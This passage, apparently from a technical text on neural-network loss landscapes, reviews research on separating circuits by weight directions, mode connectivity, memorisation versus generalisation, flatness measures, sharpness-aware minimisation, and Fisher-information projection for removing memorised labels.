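The steering formula requires pure examples of each feature. Vaintrob and Panickssery also looked for a way to separate circuits without such examples. The eigenvectors of the joint Hessian don't separate the circuits on their own. In the regression, for example, they are the sum and difference directions, neither of which isolates an input.

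Their "sphere search" uses a second network, built on top of the first, to push the weights out of the minimum along certain eigenvectors. They tried it on modular addition, where the learned embedding of the numbers forms a circle for each frequency. After the weights had moved 10 units, all four plotted circles were still recognisable. After 15, one circuit had broken, and they could identify the weight directions associated with it.

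The canyon function may explain why the weights have to move so far. On a small circle around the origin, the loss is almost constant, but on a large circle it is clearly lowest on the axes, where the network relies on one feature. Low-loss points far from the minimum can therefore reveal features that the Hessian at the minimum does not.

Vaintrob and Panickssery got the search to work after many failed attempts, and they considered it the least likely of their methods to work on large models. Its results on the digit-and-pattern network were promising but not definitive. A simplified version of the steering formula, which used pure patterns but no pure digits, worked reasonably well, though not as well as the full formula.

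The evidence for all these methods is thin. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* relies mostly on charts and orders of magnitude, with no table of eigenvalues and no comparison between training runs. Vaintrob and Panickssery claimed that the digit and pattern circuits are independent, at least in their most important directions. They promised the mathematics in a later post, but *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* doesn't provide it.

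A small overlap between the circuits' weight directions would not be strong evidence that the circuits are independent. In a space of 10,000 weights, a random vector has on average only 1% of its squared length in any given 100-dimensional subspace. We might expect more overlap than this because the two circuits pass through the same layers, but a convincing test would have to compare the measured overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

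A follow-up paper, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found that when networks learned different numbers of circuits, estimates of effective dimension from Hessian eigenvalues tended to be too high, whereas estimates of the learning coefficient behaved appropriately. If the figure of about 100 for each task came from eigenvalues, it may be too high as well.

### Paths between networks that rely on different features

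Vaintrob and Panickssery started from one network that used both features. Earlier, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues trained separate networks that relied on different features and looked for low-loss paths between them.

They added an easy clue to the class to each image. In CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, the clue was a 3-by-3 box whose position depended on the class. To find out what a network relied on, they removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and replaced the photograph. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change leave their losses unaffected.

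When the box always indicated the class, the network relied on it and ignored the photograph, whereas the digit-and-pattern network learned both features. The low-hanging fruit hypothesis allows for both outcomes. A box is far easier to recognise than an object, and once the network has learned the box, little loss remains for it to reduce by learning from the photograph.

Lubana and colleagues tried two kinds of path from a network that relied on the box to one trained without boxes. A straight path mixes the two sets of weights in gradually changing proportions. A quadratic path bends towards a third set of weights, θ₁₂:

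γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Lubana and colleagues trained θ₁₂ to keep the loss low along the quadratic path. "Quadratic" describes the path's shape, not the loss. Quadratic paths connected the networks without a barrier, but straight paths did not, even after the neurons of one network were reordered to match the other's. The low-loss quadratic paths depended on the images used to find them and generally failed on images with a changed box or photograph.

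The canyon function behaves the same way. Its loss is 0.4 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but 1.2 midway between them. A quadratic path with (−1, −1) as its third point passes through the origin, and the loss along it never exceeds 0.4.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after reordering their neurons. They don't claim the converse, that networks connected by such a path are mechanistically similar, and it fails even in linear regression. With two noisy inputs, the best solutions that use only one input have weights (0.909, 0) and (0, 0.909). Each has a mean squared error of 0.091, but the error at their midpoint is only 0.050.

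They prove a related result for a layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs the network averages. Suppose that on some example, a neuron receives an input of 1 in one network and −1 in the other. Its outputs are 1 and 0, but at the midpoint between the networks it outputs 0 instead of their average, ½. Every mismatch of this kind lowers the midpoint output. The loss can therefore stay at zero along a straight path only if matching neurons fire on the same examples.

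They argue that this is impossible for networks that rely on features of different complexity, where a feature's complexity is the number of linear pieces a ReLU network needs to read it. The barrier in this result comes from the difference in complexity, so features of similar complexity may allow a straight path. The proof also assumes that every neuron has the same positive outgoing weight. With mixed signs, the errors from different neurons could cancel.

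These barriers matter when removing an unwanted feature. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, 60% of which had a box indicating the class. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without a box. After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, accuracy was 75.7% on photographs without a box but 23.6% when a box appeared in a random position. When they kept the box and replaced the photograph, the network still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

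A likely reason is that weights that respond only to the box don't affect the output on photographs without one. The fine-tuning loss is flat in the directions that change only those weights, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the old and new weights. The other makes the network's average internal response to each class more similar for images with and without boxes. In the same test, accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%. When the photograph changed, the network chose the box's class only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

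The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When 90% of the training images had boxes, the fine-tuned network still followed the box in 46% of cases.

### Finding weight directions from individual examples

Steering and connectivity-based fine-tuning both require data that separate the features. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) instead try to find useful weight directions from ordinary data. They assume that each example uses only a few of a network's circuits.

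For each example, the method picks another at random and measures how the difference between the two outputs changes with each weight, which gives one gradient per example. It then learns a set of weight directions, called subnetworks, so that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient. In practice, it calculates how strongly each direction contributes to each example in a batch and keeps the largest 10% of these values. The reconstruction error is the length of the part of the gradient that the reconstruction misses, divided by the length of the original gradient.

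Unlike Hessian eigenvectors, these directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose half the examples have the gradient (1, 0) and the other half have (0.6, 0.8). The average of g gᵀ has one eigenvector midway between the two gradients and another perpendicular to it, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2. Neither eigenvector matches either gradient. A method limited to one direction per example can recover the two gradients exactly.

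| Network | Directions learned | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two neurons, with ReLU outputs | 5 | 19% |
| Ten weighted sums of ten inputs, through five neurons | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs, through four hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of the language model TinyStories-8M | 100 | 40% |
| One block of the image classifier MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

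In the three toy networks in the table, each learned direction corresponded mainly to one input. For the weighted sums, Chrisman and colleagues used the directions to estimate the original coefficients, and the estimates explained 92% of the variance in those coefficients. In another test, 30 inputs were active in six groups of five. The method learned one direction for each group and left two directions unused.

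They attribute part of the squaring network's 32% error to their own settings, which allowed each example only half a direction on average. They attribute the error in the two-neuron network to interference when several features are active at once.

They then moved the weights along one learned direction at a time. In the network with five features and two neurons, this mainly changed the outputs on examples with the corresponding feature, and a long enough step switched that feature off. In the squaring network, long steps eventually changed other outputs too, but much less than the intended output.

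Some directions in the language model were easy to interpret, such as one that strongly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". But Chrisman and colleagues used little computing power for the two larger models and describe those results as mostly qualitative. In the image classifier, about 40% of the directions went unused.

The digit-and-pattern network would be a difficult test because every mixed image contains both features. Gradients from images where only one feature is readable might separate the features, but both circuits would be active on most images.

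The method also assumes that gradients at the current weights predict the effect of larger changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) warns that gradient-based measures are often poor guides to which parts of a network affect its output. That paper belongs to a related line of work that splits the weights themselves into components. Chrisman and colleagues instead reconstruct gradients, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out.

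These methods train the components to add up to the original weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists three further requirements. Each component should be as computationally simple as possible, each input should activate as few components as possible, and removing any combination of the components inactive on that input should leave the output unchanged. Researchers have applied the approach to a transformer with 28 million weights, not counting embeddings. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a method that ties each component to the activations it reads and writes, and reports editable components in Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model.

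Redundant features make these requirements harder to interpret. If both the digit and the pattern are clear, removing either circuit alone may leave the output nearly unchanged, but removing both would not. A method that minimises the number of active components could then label one circuit inactive even though the network used both.

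## Two-layer networks that can memorise their training set

The digit-and-pattern network could only fit its patterns by memorising them. Networks can also memorise examples that follow a rule, storing each answer separately instead of learning the rule. Memorising the answers and learning the rule can both fit the training set exactly. If flat minima generalise better, we should be able to tell the two solutions apart by the curvature of the training loss.

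The toy models below use squared-error loss, and the classifiers use cross-entropy. The quadratic approximation appears only in the analysis of stability.

### Training examples stored as features

Elhage and colleagues gave their superposition model practically unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on limited sets of examples. They used 10,000 features and, in the main experiment, two hidden neurons. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten nonzero features. They rescaled every example to length 1.

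In networks trained on few examples, the hidden directions of the features are scattered irregularly. But the network represents each training example as if it were a feature, with the examples' hidden vectors at the corners of a regular polygon.

Sparse data make this possible. Two examples have only 0.01 active features in common on average, so a training set of T examples resembles T features that are never active together. Suppose that no two examples share a feature, and that their hidden vectors have length R and are evenly spaced around a circle. When the network receives one example, that example's features get a signal proportional to R², and the features of its neighbours get one proportional to R² cos(2π/T). Negative biases can remove the weaker signal, and the output is then correct if

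R²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1.

This gives a length of 1.2 for five examples and 22.5 for 100. Two neurons can therefore memorise any number of such examples, but the hidden vectors have to grow roughly in proportion to T.

With a large training set, the network instead arranges five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. But storing the examples isn't an obvious mistake when there are few of them. A small training set is also consistent with inputs built from T fixed patterns, in which case the polygon of stored examples would generalise.

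Between these two regimes, neither the examples nor the features have a clear arrangement, and the test loss peaks. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four training sets of each size, so the peak isn't due to one unusual sample. The peak is a case of double descent, which linear regression shows when its targets are noisy. Here the targets are the inputs themselves and contain no noise. They attribute the peak to compression, since two neurons can't represent 10,000 features without error. They also found double descent with wider hidden layers, where adding neurons or examples sometimes raised the test loss.

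Two outside researchers replicated the main result in comments published with the article. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and his test loss peaked as high as 5,000 instead of 1.01. Nobody found the cause of the difference. Marius Hobbhahn also saw a peak in test loss with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

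Jermyn also asked what determines when a network switches from examples to features. If the switch happened because weight decay penalised the long hidden vectors too heavily, stronger weight decay should make it happen earlier, but it had no visible effect. The switch depended on how often each feature appeared. Networks trained at very different levels of sparsity switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clear with more hidden neurons.

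A network can use both strategies at once. Jermyn trained networks on 30,000 examples and repeated one of them. Two or three copies made no difference, but with five copies the repeated example got its own hidden direction alongside four of the ordinary features and displaced the fifth. These results fit a rough count, in which five copies of an example of length 1 contribute 5 to the total squared length of the training set, while each feature contributes 30,000/10,000 = 3 on average. But the same count would put the switch from examples to features at 10,000 examples whatever the sparsity, which is not what Jermyn found.

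### What the fall in test loss shows

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, and 22 training sets of between 3 and 40,000 examples. The test loss peaked at 500 examples, as did a measure of how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. The correlation between the two was 0.98.

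They use linear regression to explain how this can happen. Noise in the targets shifts the fitted weights most near the peak. In a linear model, the weights are also the rates at which the output responds to the inputs, so the error and the sensitivity rise together. The superposition model has no noise in its targets, so this explanation shows how the two could peak together but doesn't identify why they do in that model.

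The drop after the peak is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. With 40,000 examples, the network had a test loss of 0.9932, slightly higher than the 0.9924 from a model that ignores its input and always outputs the average training example. Since every example has length 1, always outputting zero gives a loss of 1, and recovering five of the 1,000 features perfectly would lower that by only about 0.005. The pentagon in the hidden layer is therefore much better evidence than the test loss that the network learned generalising features.

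Sun and colleagues then trained small language models of different depths and widths. Among models of the same size, those with lower test loss were also less sensitive to their inputs if the models had at least 10 million weights. At two smaller sizes, this relationship was absent or slightly reversed.

This sensitivity is to changes in the input, whereas flatness concerns changes to the weights. Henighan and colleagues also trained their memorising and generalising networks on different training sets, so comparing the networks' curvature would mix the effect of memorising with the effect of the data. A fair comparison needs a memorising and a generalising solution to the same problem.

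### Two solutions to the same problem

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, builds such a pair by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the target is x₁x₂, the product of the first two. The other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. Both solutions are two-layer ReLU networks of the form

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The memorising network has one neuron per training example. For an example s with target y, and with r a positive number that sets the scale, that neuron has

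w = rs, b = −r(d − 1) and a = y/r.

When the input is s, the inner product s·s equals d, so the neuron receives r and outputs r, and the network outputs y. Any other input differs from s in at least one coordinate, so its inner product with s is at most d − 2. The neuron then receives −r or less and outputs 0. The network therefore fits every training example and outputs 0 for all other inputs.

The generalising network has one neuron for each pattern of the relevant inputs. With two relevant inputs, there are four patterns (z₁, z₂). The neuron for each pattern has weights rz₁ and rz₂ on the first two inputs and zero on the others, with bias b = −r and output weight a = z₁z₂/r. Exactly one neuron fires for any input, and the output is always x₁x₂.

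Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, had already defined a family of such networks, whose neurons match patterns of the first C input coordinates. Each network computes x₁x₂ correctly but uses 2^C neurons. If C = d, every possible input has its own neuron, and deleting the neurons for inputs outside the training set gives exactly the memorising network.

### Which solution is flatter

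Both networks fit exactly, so the Hessian is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output. Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, is the average squared length of g. Only one neuron fires on each example, and it contributes:

- r² from the outgoing weight a, because the output changes at the rate r,
- d/r² from the incoming weights, because the rates are a times the inputs and each has magnitude 1/r,
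- 1/r² from the bias.

The trace is therefore

r² + (d + 1)/r²

for both networks. It doesn't depend on how many examples share a neuron. With d = 20 and r = 1, it is 1 + 21 = 22.

The individual eigenvalues of the two networks are very different. Each example in the memorising network has its own neuron, so the gradients involve separate weights and are perpendicular. With 1,000 examples, the Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of 22/1,000 = 0.022. In the generalising network, about 250 examples share each neuron. Their gradients have the same entries for the outgoing weight, the bias and the two relevant inputs, and these entries have a combined squared length of 4. Since a quarter of the examples contribute, the curvature in this direction is about 4/4 = 1. The 18 irrelevant inputs vary independently and each add a curvature of about 0.25.

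| With d = 20, r = 1 and 1,000 examples | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons used | 1,000 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 22 | 22 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1 |
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 1,000 | 76 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 382,000 | 16 |

Which network is flatter depends on the measure. The memorising network is about 45 times flatter when measured by its largest eigenvalue, and the two networks tie on the trace. But the generalising network has far fewer curved directions, which matters more for the volume of the valley. Both networks can be brought to the same width by adding unused neurons with all weights at zero, which add no curvature.

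The four steepest directions of the generalising network are shared directions, because each gets its curvature from about 250 examples. Every curved direction of the memorising network is example-specific.

The two networks still tie when r is chosen to make the trace as small as possible. Wen and colleagues, who studied the same target earlier, proved that no exact fit by a network of this kind can have a trace below a certain bound. With the loss used here, the bound is 2√(d + 1), or 9.17 for d = 20. Both networks reach it when r = 2.14, so the flattest possible solutions include one that memorises and one that generalises.

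Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest networks do generalise if they have no biases, given somewhat more training examples than input dimensions. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron without a bias fires on either x or −x for almost every input x. It therefore responds to about half of all inputs and can't single out one example.

### The norm of the weights

The squared norm does differ between the two solutions. Each of the 1,000 memorising neurons contributes 20 from its incoming weights, 361 from its bias and 1 from its outgoing weight, a total of 382. Each generalising neuron contributes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Weight decay penalises this norm, so it favours the generalising solution.

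A network that reads more inputs than necessary loses some of this advantage. With C = 10, it has 1,024 neurons and a squared norm of 94,208, so the memorising network has the smaller norm if there are fewer than 247 training examples. Harwani therefore states the result only for a large enough training set.

The gap in squared norm also depends on the construction. Halving a memorising neuron's incoming weights and changing its bias from −19 to −9 leaves its output unchanged on every input, but cuts its squared norm from 382 to 87. Rescaling also changes the norms, as it did sharpness. If each of the original networks uses the value of r that minimises its squared norm, the squared norms are about 39,000 and 14. The memorising network's squared norm is still thousands of times larger, so neither choice affects the conclusion.

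### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step it computes the gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current weights, then uses that gradient to update the current weights. In a sharp valley, the gradient is much larger a little way uphill, so SAM takes larger steps than ordinary gradient descent.

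Chang and Khanna analyse SAM with the quadratic approximation. Let u be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, where the gradient is λu. To simplify the analysis, they let the distance uphill be proportional to the gradient, with a constant γ, instead of fixing it at ρ. SAM's gradient is then λ(1 + γλ)u. With learning rate η, gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηλ at each step, and SAM multiplies it by

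1 − ηλ(1 + γλ).

Gradient descent is stable if ηλ is below 2, while SAM is stable only if ηλ(1 + γλ) is also below 2. If η and γ are both 1, gradient descent is stable for eigenvalues below 2 and SAM for eigenvalues below 1. At an eigenvalue of 1.5, each step of gradient descent halves the size of the error, while each step of SAM multiplies it by 2.75.

Harwani applies this to the memorising network, whose non-zero eigenvalues all equal the trace divided by the number of examples. In the worked example, these eigenvalues lie between 1 and 2 when r is between about 0.10 and 0.145. In that range, gradient descent can settle at the memorising solution but SAM can't. Harwani suggests that weight decay first brings the network into such a low-norm range, and SAM then makes it leave the memorising solution sooner.

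The worked example gives only limited support for this explanation. At r = 0.145, the generalising network has a largest eigenvalue of about 36, so it is unstable under both methods, and instability under SAM isn't specific to memorisation. A small r also doesn't imply a small norm. The memorising network's norm is lowest at r = 0.23, and as r falls further, the outgoing weights grow faster than the others shrink. With these settings, reducing the norm would not bring the network into the window, although other learning rates would move the window.

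Unlike the simplified form, SAM in practice moves a fixed distance ρ uphill, which keeps the error along an eigenvector bounded whenever gradient descent is stable. The weights end up oscillating at a distance of ηλρ/(2 − ηλ) from the minimum along that eigenvector. With η = 1, λ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, this distance is 0.3. SAM might still leave a narrow valley if the oscillation carries it beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds, but the linear analysis can't show whether this happens.

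Chang and Khanna conclude more generally that training on small batches favours solutions in which many examples share features, and that SAM strengthens this effect. Their measure, coherence, is high when the loss curves in the same directions for different examples. Under their bounds, a coherent solution can remain stable at a higher learning rate than an incoherent one with the same largest eigenvalue.

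The two networks in Harwani's pair have different largest eigenvalues. With full batches, the memorising network is stable up to a learning rate of 91 and the generalising one only up to 2. With one example per batch, stability depends on the curvature of the single example, which is 22 in both networks, so both become unstable above a learning rate of 2/22 = 0.091. The preference for shared features doesn't appear with either batch size.

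Sharing does speed up learning, because many examples correct an error along a shared direction, while only one corrects an error along an example-specific direction. This may explain why networks that Chang and Khanna started near solutions with a small C converged faster. When they trained networks from scratch, SAM at its strongest setting reduced the largest eigenvalue from 6.8 to 3.8 but also halved the coherence. That drop in coherence is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM favours coherent solutions.

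Wen and colleagues tested SAM on the same target with 30 inputs and 100 examples. In a network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalised much worse. In a network without biases, SAM generalised perfectly. It also generalised almost perfectly in a network that kept the biases but divided the hidden layer's activations by their overall length, even though that network also has a memorising solution of minimal trace.

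### Flatness and weight decay in modular addition

Harwani then tested the idea on one- and two-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97 or 113 on 30% of the pairs. Training used cross-entropy loss, full batches and five seeds per setting. A run counted as generalising once its accuracy on both the training and held-out pairs exceeded 99%. For SAM, Harwani tried nine values of ρ, from 0.01 to 1.25.

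| Training method | Runs that generalised | Largest eigenvalue at the end (one layer, modulus 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0 of 20 | 0.002 |
| SAM alone | 0 of 180 | 0.00001 to 0.002 |
| Weight decay alone | 19 of 20 | 0.16 |
| SAM and weight decay | 179 of 180 | 0.05 to 6.5 |

SAM alone usually produced very flat solutions, but none of them generalised. Their average accuracy on held-out pairs was between 28% and 45%, depending on the setting. Flatness was therefore not enough to produce generalisation in these experiments. Nearly every run with weight decay generalised, despite ending at a sharper minimum.

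Adding SAM to weight decay often made the networks generalise sooner. With weight decay alone, the one-layer network with modulus 97 needed about 11,200 passes through the training set on average. Adding SAM with ρ = 1 reduced this to about 2,800. The median speed-up over the five seeds was 3.99. With modulus 113 the best speed-up was 3.4, and for two-layer networks it was 2.0 at most. SAM computes two gradients per step, so a fourfold speed-up saves about half the computation and a twofold one saves nothing.

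Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatter solutions, but the final eigenvalues don't fit this explanation well. In the fastest setting, the combined method ended with an eigenvalue of 0.73, against 0.16 for weight decay alone. The combined method found much flatter solutions only in the two-layer networks. However, the eigenvalues come from three seeds and were measured at the end of training, so they are weak evidence about the curvature when the networks began to generalise.

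Cross-entropy makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because curvatures shrink as a classifier becomes more confident. Weight decay limits this confidence, so the networks trained without it may look flat partly because they are confident about the training pairs. The hand-built pair avoids this problem because it uses squared error.

Weight decay isn't always necessary either. Gromov's network of squared neurons learned modular addition without it, though it was trained on about half of the pairs. Harwani also notes that networks trained with a different optimiser have generalised at substantially larger norms, and limits the claim about norms to the kind of training used here.

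Adding SAM to weight decay also sped up training on image and text classification. These experiments used low thresholds for success, such as 54% accuracy on film reviews with two possible labels. Harwani does not claim that they isolate the cause of generalisation.

### Could flatness still be necessary?

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue that flatness may be necessary for generalisation. They measure relative flatness, which weights the curvature of one layer by the size of that layer's weights. For a network with a single output, the last layer's relative flatness is the squared norm of its weights times the trace of its part of the Hessian, and low values mean a flat solution. Rescaling neurons doesn't change the measure, so it avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection.

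In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, this value stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply when it began to generalise. Han and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded sharp solutions. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with this term reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. When they removed the term after 200 epochs and applied standard regularisation, the accuracy recovered and the value fell from 2,210 to 1.9. On a hundred classes of ImageNet photographs, the term lowered accuracy from about 43% to 38%.

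Harwani's runs with SAM alone are consistent with flatness being necessary for generalisation, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Han and colleagues say that a flat network also needs features that represent the whole data distribution, and that encouraging flatter minima doesn't improve generalisation much. The runs that generalised at sharp minima are a more direct challenge. For one layer and modulus 97, the relative-flatness measure, which is higher for sharper minima, averaged 741 for the networks in the fastest setting, which generalised, and 27 for those trained with neither method, which didn't.

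But this measure also depends on confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the scores and raises this probability to 0.9999, without changing which class it chooses for any input. The squared norm of the weights becomes four times larger, but the curvature falls so much that the product is 24 times smaller. This weakens the evidence from Harwani's comparison and from the intervention by Han and colleagues. Rewarding high values of the measure discourages confident predictions, and Han and colleagues report that the reward conflicts with the cross-entropy loss. The lower accuracy may come from that conflict rather than from sharpness.

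Under squared error, relative flatness can distinguish the hand-built solutions. The last layer's part of the Hessian has trace r² in both networks, but the layer's weights have squared norm 1,000/r² in the memorising network and 4/r² in the generalising one. Relative flatness multiplies the trace by the squared norm, so it is 1,000 for the memorising network and 4 for the generalising one, whatever the value of r. The difference comes entirely from the norm, so Harwani's disagreement with Han and colleagues is partly about whether a measure that includes the norm should count as flatness.

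The hand-built pair shows that equally flat solutions can generalise perfectly or not at all, but not that training reaches either one. In real memorisation, the examples may also overlap more. The superposition model stored many examples in two neurons, so its examples shared weights and their gradients may not have been perpendicular. If they weren't, the eigenvalues would not all equal the trace divided by the number of examples, and the curvature due to one memorised example would be harder to separate from the rest.

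## Weight directions shared by many examples and directions specific to one

In the hand-built pair, one network memorised all its training examples and the other memorised none. Trained networks tend to memorise some of theirs. For example, a classifier can recognise most of its training images by features that also work on new images, but store separate answers for a few mislabelled ones. Bernstein et al. and Merullo et al. tried to remove the stored answers by keeping the part of the weights that lies along high-curvature directions and deleting the rest.

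The two linear models below use squared-error loss, for which the quadratic approximation is exact. The classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, and for them the approximation holds only for small steps.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear model that has two kinds of input. The informative inputs determine the target. The others are random numbers that are unrelated to the target but together identify each example. Some training labels have the wrong sign, and the model can use the random inputs to fit these errors.

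In a small example, the correct target u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model receives 2u as its only informative input, plus 50 barcode inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. It trains on 200 examples, and each label has the wrong sign with probability 0.1.

The average label for a given u is 0.8u, and the labels vary around it with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With unlimited data, the barcode would be uncorrelated with this variation and its best weights would be zero. In a sample of 200, chance correlations make the barcode weights non-zero. These weights reduce the training error, but on new examples they only add noise to the prediction.

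Suppose we delete the barcode weights after training, without refitting the others. With n examples, r informative inputs, d barcode inputs and total noise variance V, the mean squared error on new, correctly labelled examples falls on average by

V d/(n − r − d − 1).

The formula requires n − r to be greater than d + 1. In the small instance, deleting the barcode weights lowers the error on new examples by 0.36 × 50/148, or 0.122, from 0.164 to 0.042. Nearly all of the remaining error arises because the model predicts about 0.8u instead of u. The deletion also raises the error on the training labels, including the wrong ones, from 0.268 to 0.359. With 2,000 examples, the barcode weights would be much smaller, and deleting them would lower the error on new examples by only 0.009.

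The curvature along each weight is the mean square of its input, which is 4 for the informative input and 1 for each barcode input. Keeping only the highest-curvature direction therefore roughly amounts to deleting the barcode. But this gap in curvature is an assumption of the model. If the informative input were u/2, its curvature would be 0.25, and the same procedure would delete the useful weight first. The barcode model explains how deleting low-curvature directions can help, but not why memorised answers would be stored there.

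### Dividing by the number of examples

Curvature is an average over examples, so if only one example depends on a weight direction, the curvature along that direction is that example's curvature divided by the size of the data set.

We can build this into a linear model by replacing the barcode with private inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with a private input that equals 1 on that example and 0 on all others. The examples also have a shared input u, which equals the correct target. One example has u = 1 but is wrongly labeled −1. The model fits all 1,000 labels with a weight of 1 on the shared input and a weight of −2 on the mislabeled example's private input.

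The curvature of the average loss is 1 along the shared weight and 0.001 along the private one. The curvature of the mislabelled example's loss is 1 along both. Deleting the private weight raises that example's loss from 0 to 2 but raises the average loss by only 0.002, whereas deleting the shared weight raises the average by 0.5. Without the private weight, the model outputs 1 for the mislabelled example, which is the right answer.

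The hand-built memorising network had small eigenvalues for the same reason, and there too the memorised examples shared no directions.

### Fisher information

Both groups measure curvature with the Fisher information. For a given input, let p_c be the probability that the network assigns to answer c, and let s_c be the gradient of log p_c with respect to the weights. The Fisher information is the matrix

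F = E[Σ_c p_c s_c s_cᵀ],

where E averages over inputs. The sum weights each answer by the network's own probability, so the calculation needs no labels. A small step d in weight space moves the output probabilities by about ½dᵀFd, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

F is closely related to the Hessian of the loss. When answers are drawn from the network's own probabilities, the average second derivative of −log p_c is also F (*Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, 2017). The training loss uses the recorded labels, so its Hessian can differ from F. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), the two matrices approach each other as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, F equals the matrix E[JᵀAJ]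 from the chapter on linear regression, which is the Hessian without its residual term. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this equality to edit language models.

Some researchers use "Fisher" for a version computed from only the gradient for the recorded label. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) calls this version the empirical Fisher. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the recorded one a probability of 0.99, and moving the weights along some direction changes the score at rate 1. Along that direction, the Fisher information is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the empirical version is 0.01² = 0.0001. At a probability of ½, both are 0.25.

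The same numbers complicate the averaging argument. A memorised example can have a small effect on F because it is one among many, or because the network is very confident about it.

### Image classifiers trained on noise

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs with two kinds of noise. They added 500 images of random pixels with random labels, equal to 1% of the training set, and changed 10% of the photographs' labels to wrong ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, which required memorising the noise.

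They then calculated the exact Fisher information for one layer at a time, kept only the component of that layer's weights along the top k eigenvectors, and measured accuracy again. In the first layer, about 45 directions, roughly a tenth of the 432 in a standard ResNet-20, were enough for near-maximum accuracy on photographs. Accuracy on the random images stayed below 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on the training and test photographs rose together as k increased.

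In the last layer, the method failed to separate the directions used for photographs from those used for random images. Accuracy on both rose at the same rate, and the top 5% or so of directions held nearly all the information needed for both. Bernstein and colleagues infer that the network represents the two kinds of image in the same way by that point.

Keeping only the top directions of the first layer did not fully remove the memorised wrong labels, but the network then gave the true label for the mislabelled photographs far more often than chance. This matches the private-input model, where deleting the stored exception leaves the shared rule to determine the output. When all layers were projected at once, accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell as more directions were kept.

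The result also depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues averaged over to calculate F. In the third-to-last layer, the separation was clear when they used only correctly labelled photographs, and weaker when they sampled from the whole training set. Across all layers together, it largely disappeared with the full set. Since F doesn't use labels, leaving out the mislabelled photographs affects it only by removing the inputs on which the network has memorised an answer. Someone who wants to clean up a real network usually doesn't know which inputs those are.

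### How specific the directions are

The experiments also allow a direct test of whether low-curvature directions belong to single examples. If c_i is the curvature that example i contributes along some eigenvector, then the participation ratio for n examples is

(Σ c_i)²/(n Σ c_i²).

It equals 1 when all n examples contribute equally and 1/n when only one contributes. If 100 examples out of 1,000 contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, it is 0.1.

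In the first layer of the network with random images, this ratio fell about tenfold from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones. As expected from the averaging argument, photographs contributed most to the top eigenvectors, and random images had their largest share at the bottom. But a tenfold fall is modest for a training set of 50,500 images. If most images contribute to the top eigenvectors, thousands still contribute to the bottom ones.

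The prediction failed for mislabelled photographs, which contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones at every level of curvature. A mislabelled photograph of a ship still has the edges and colours of a ship, so it probably relies on many of the same first-layer directions as other photographs of ships. The projection still separated true from false labels, so averaging can't fully explain that result.

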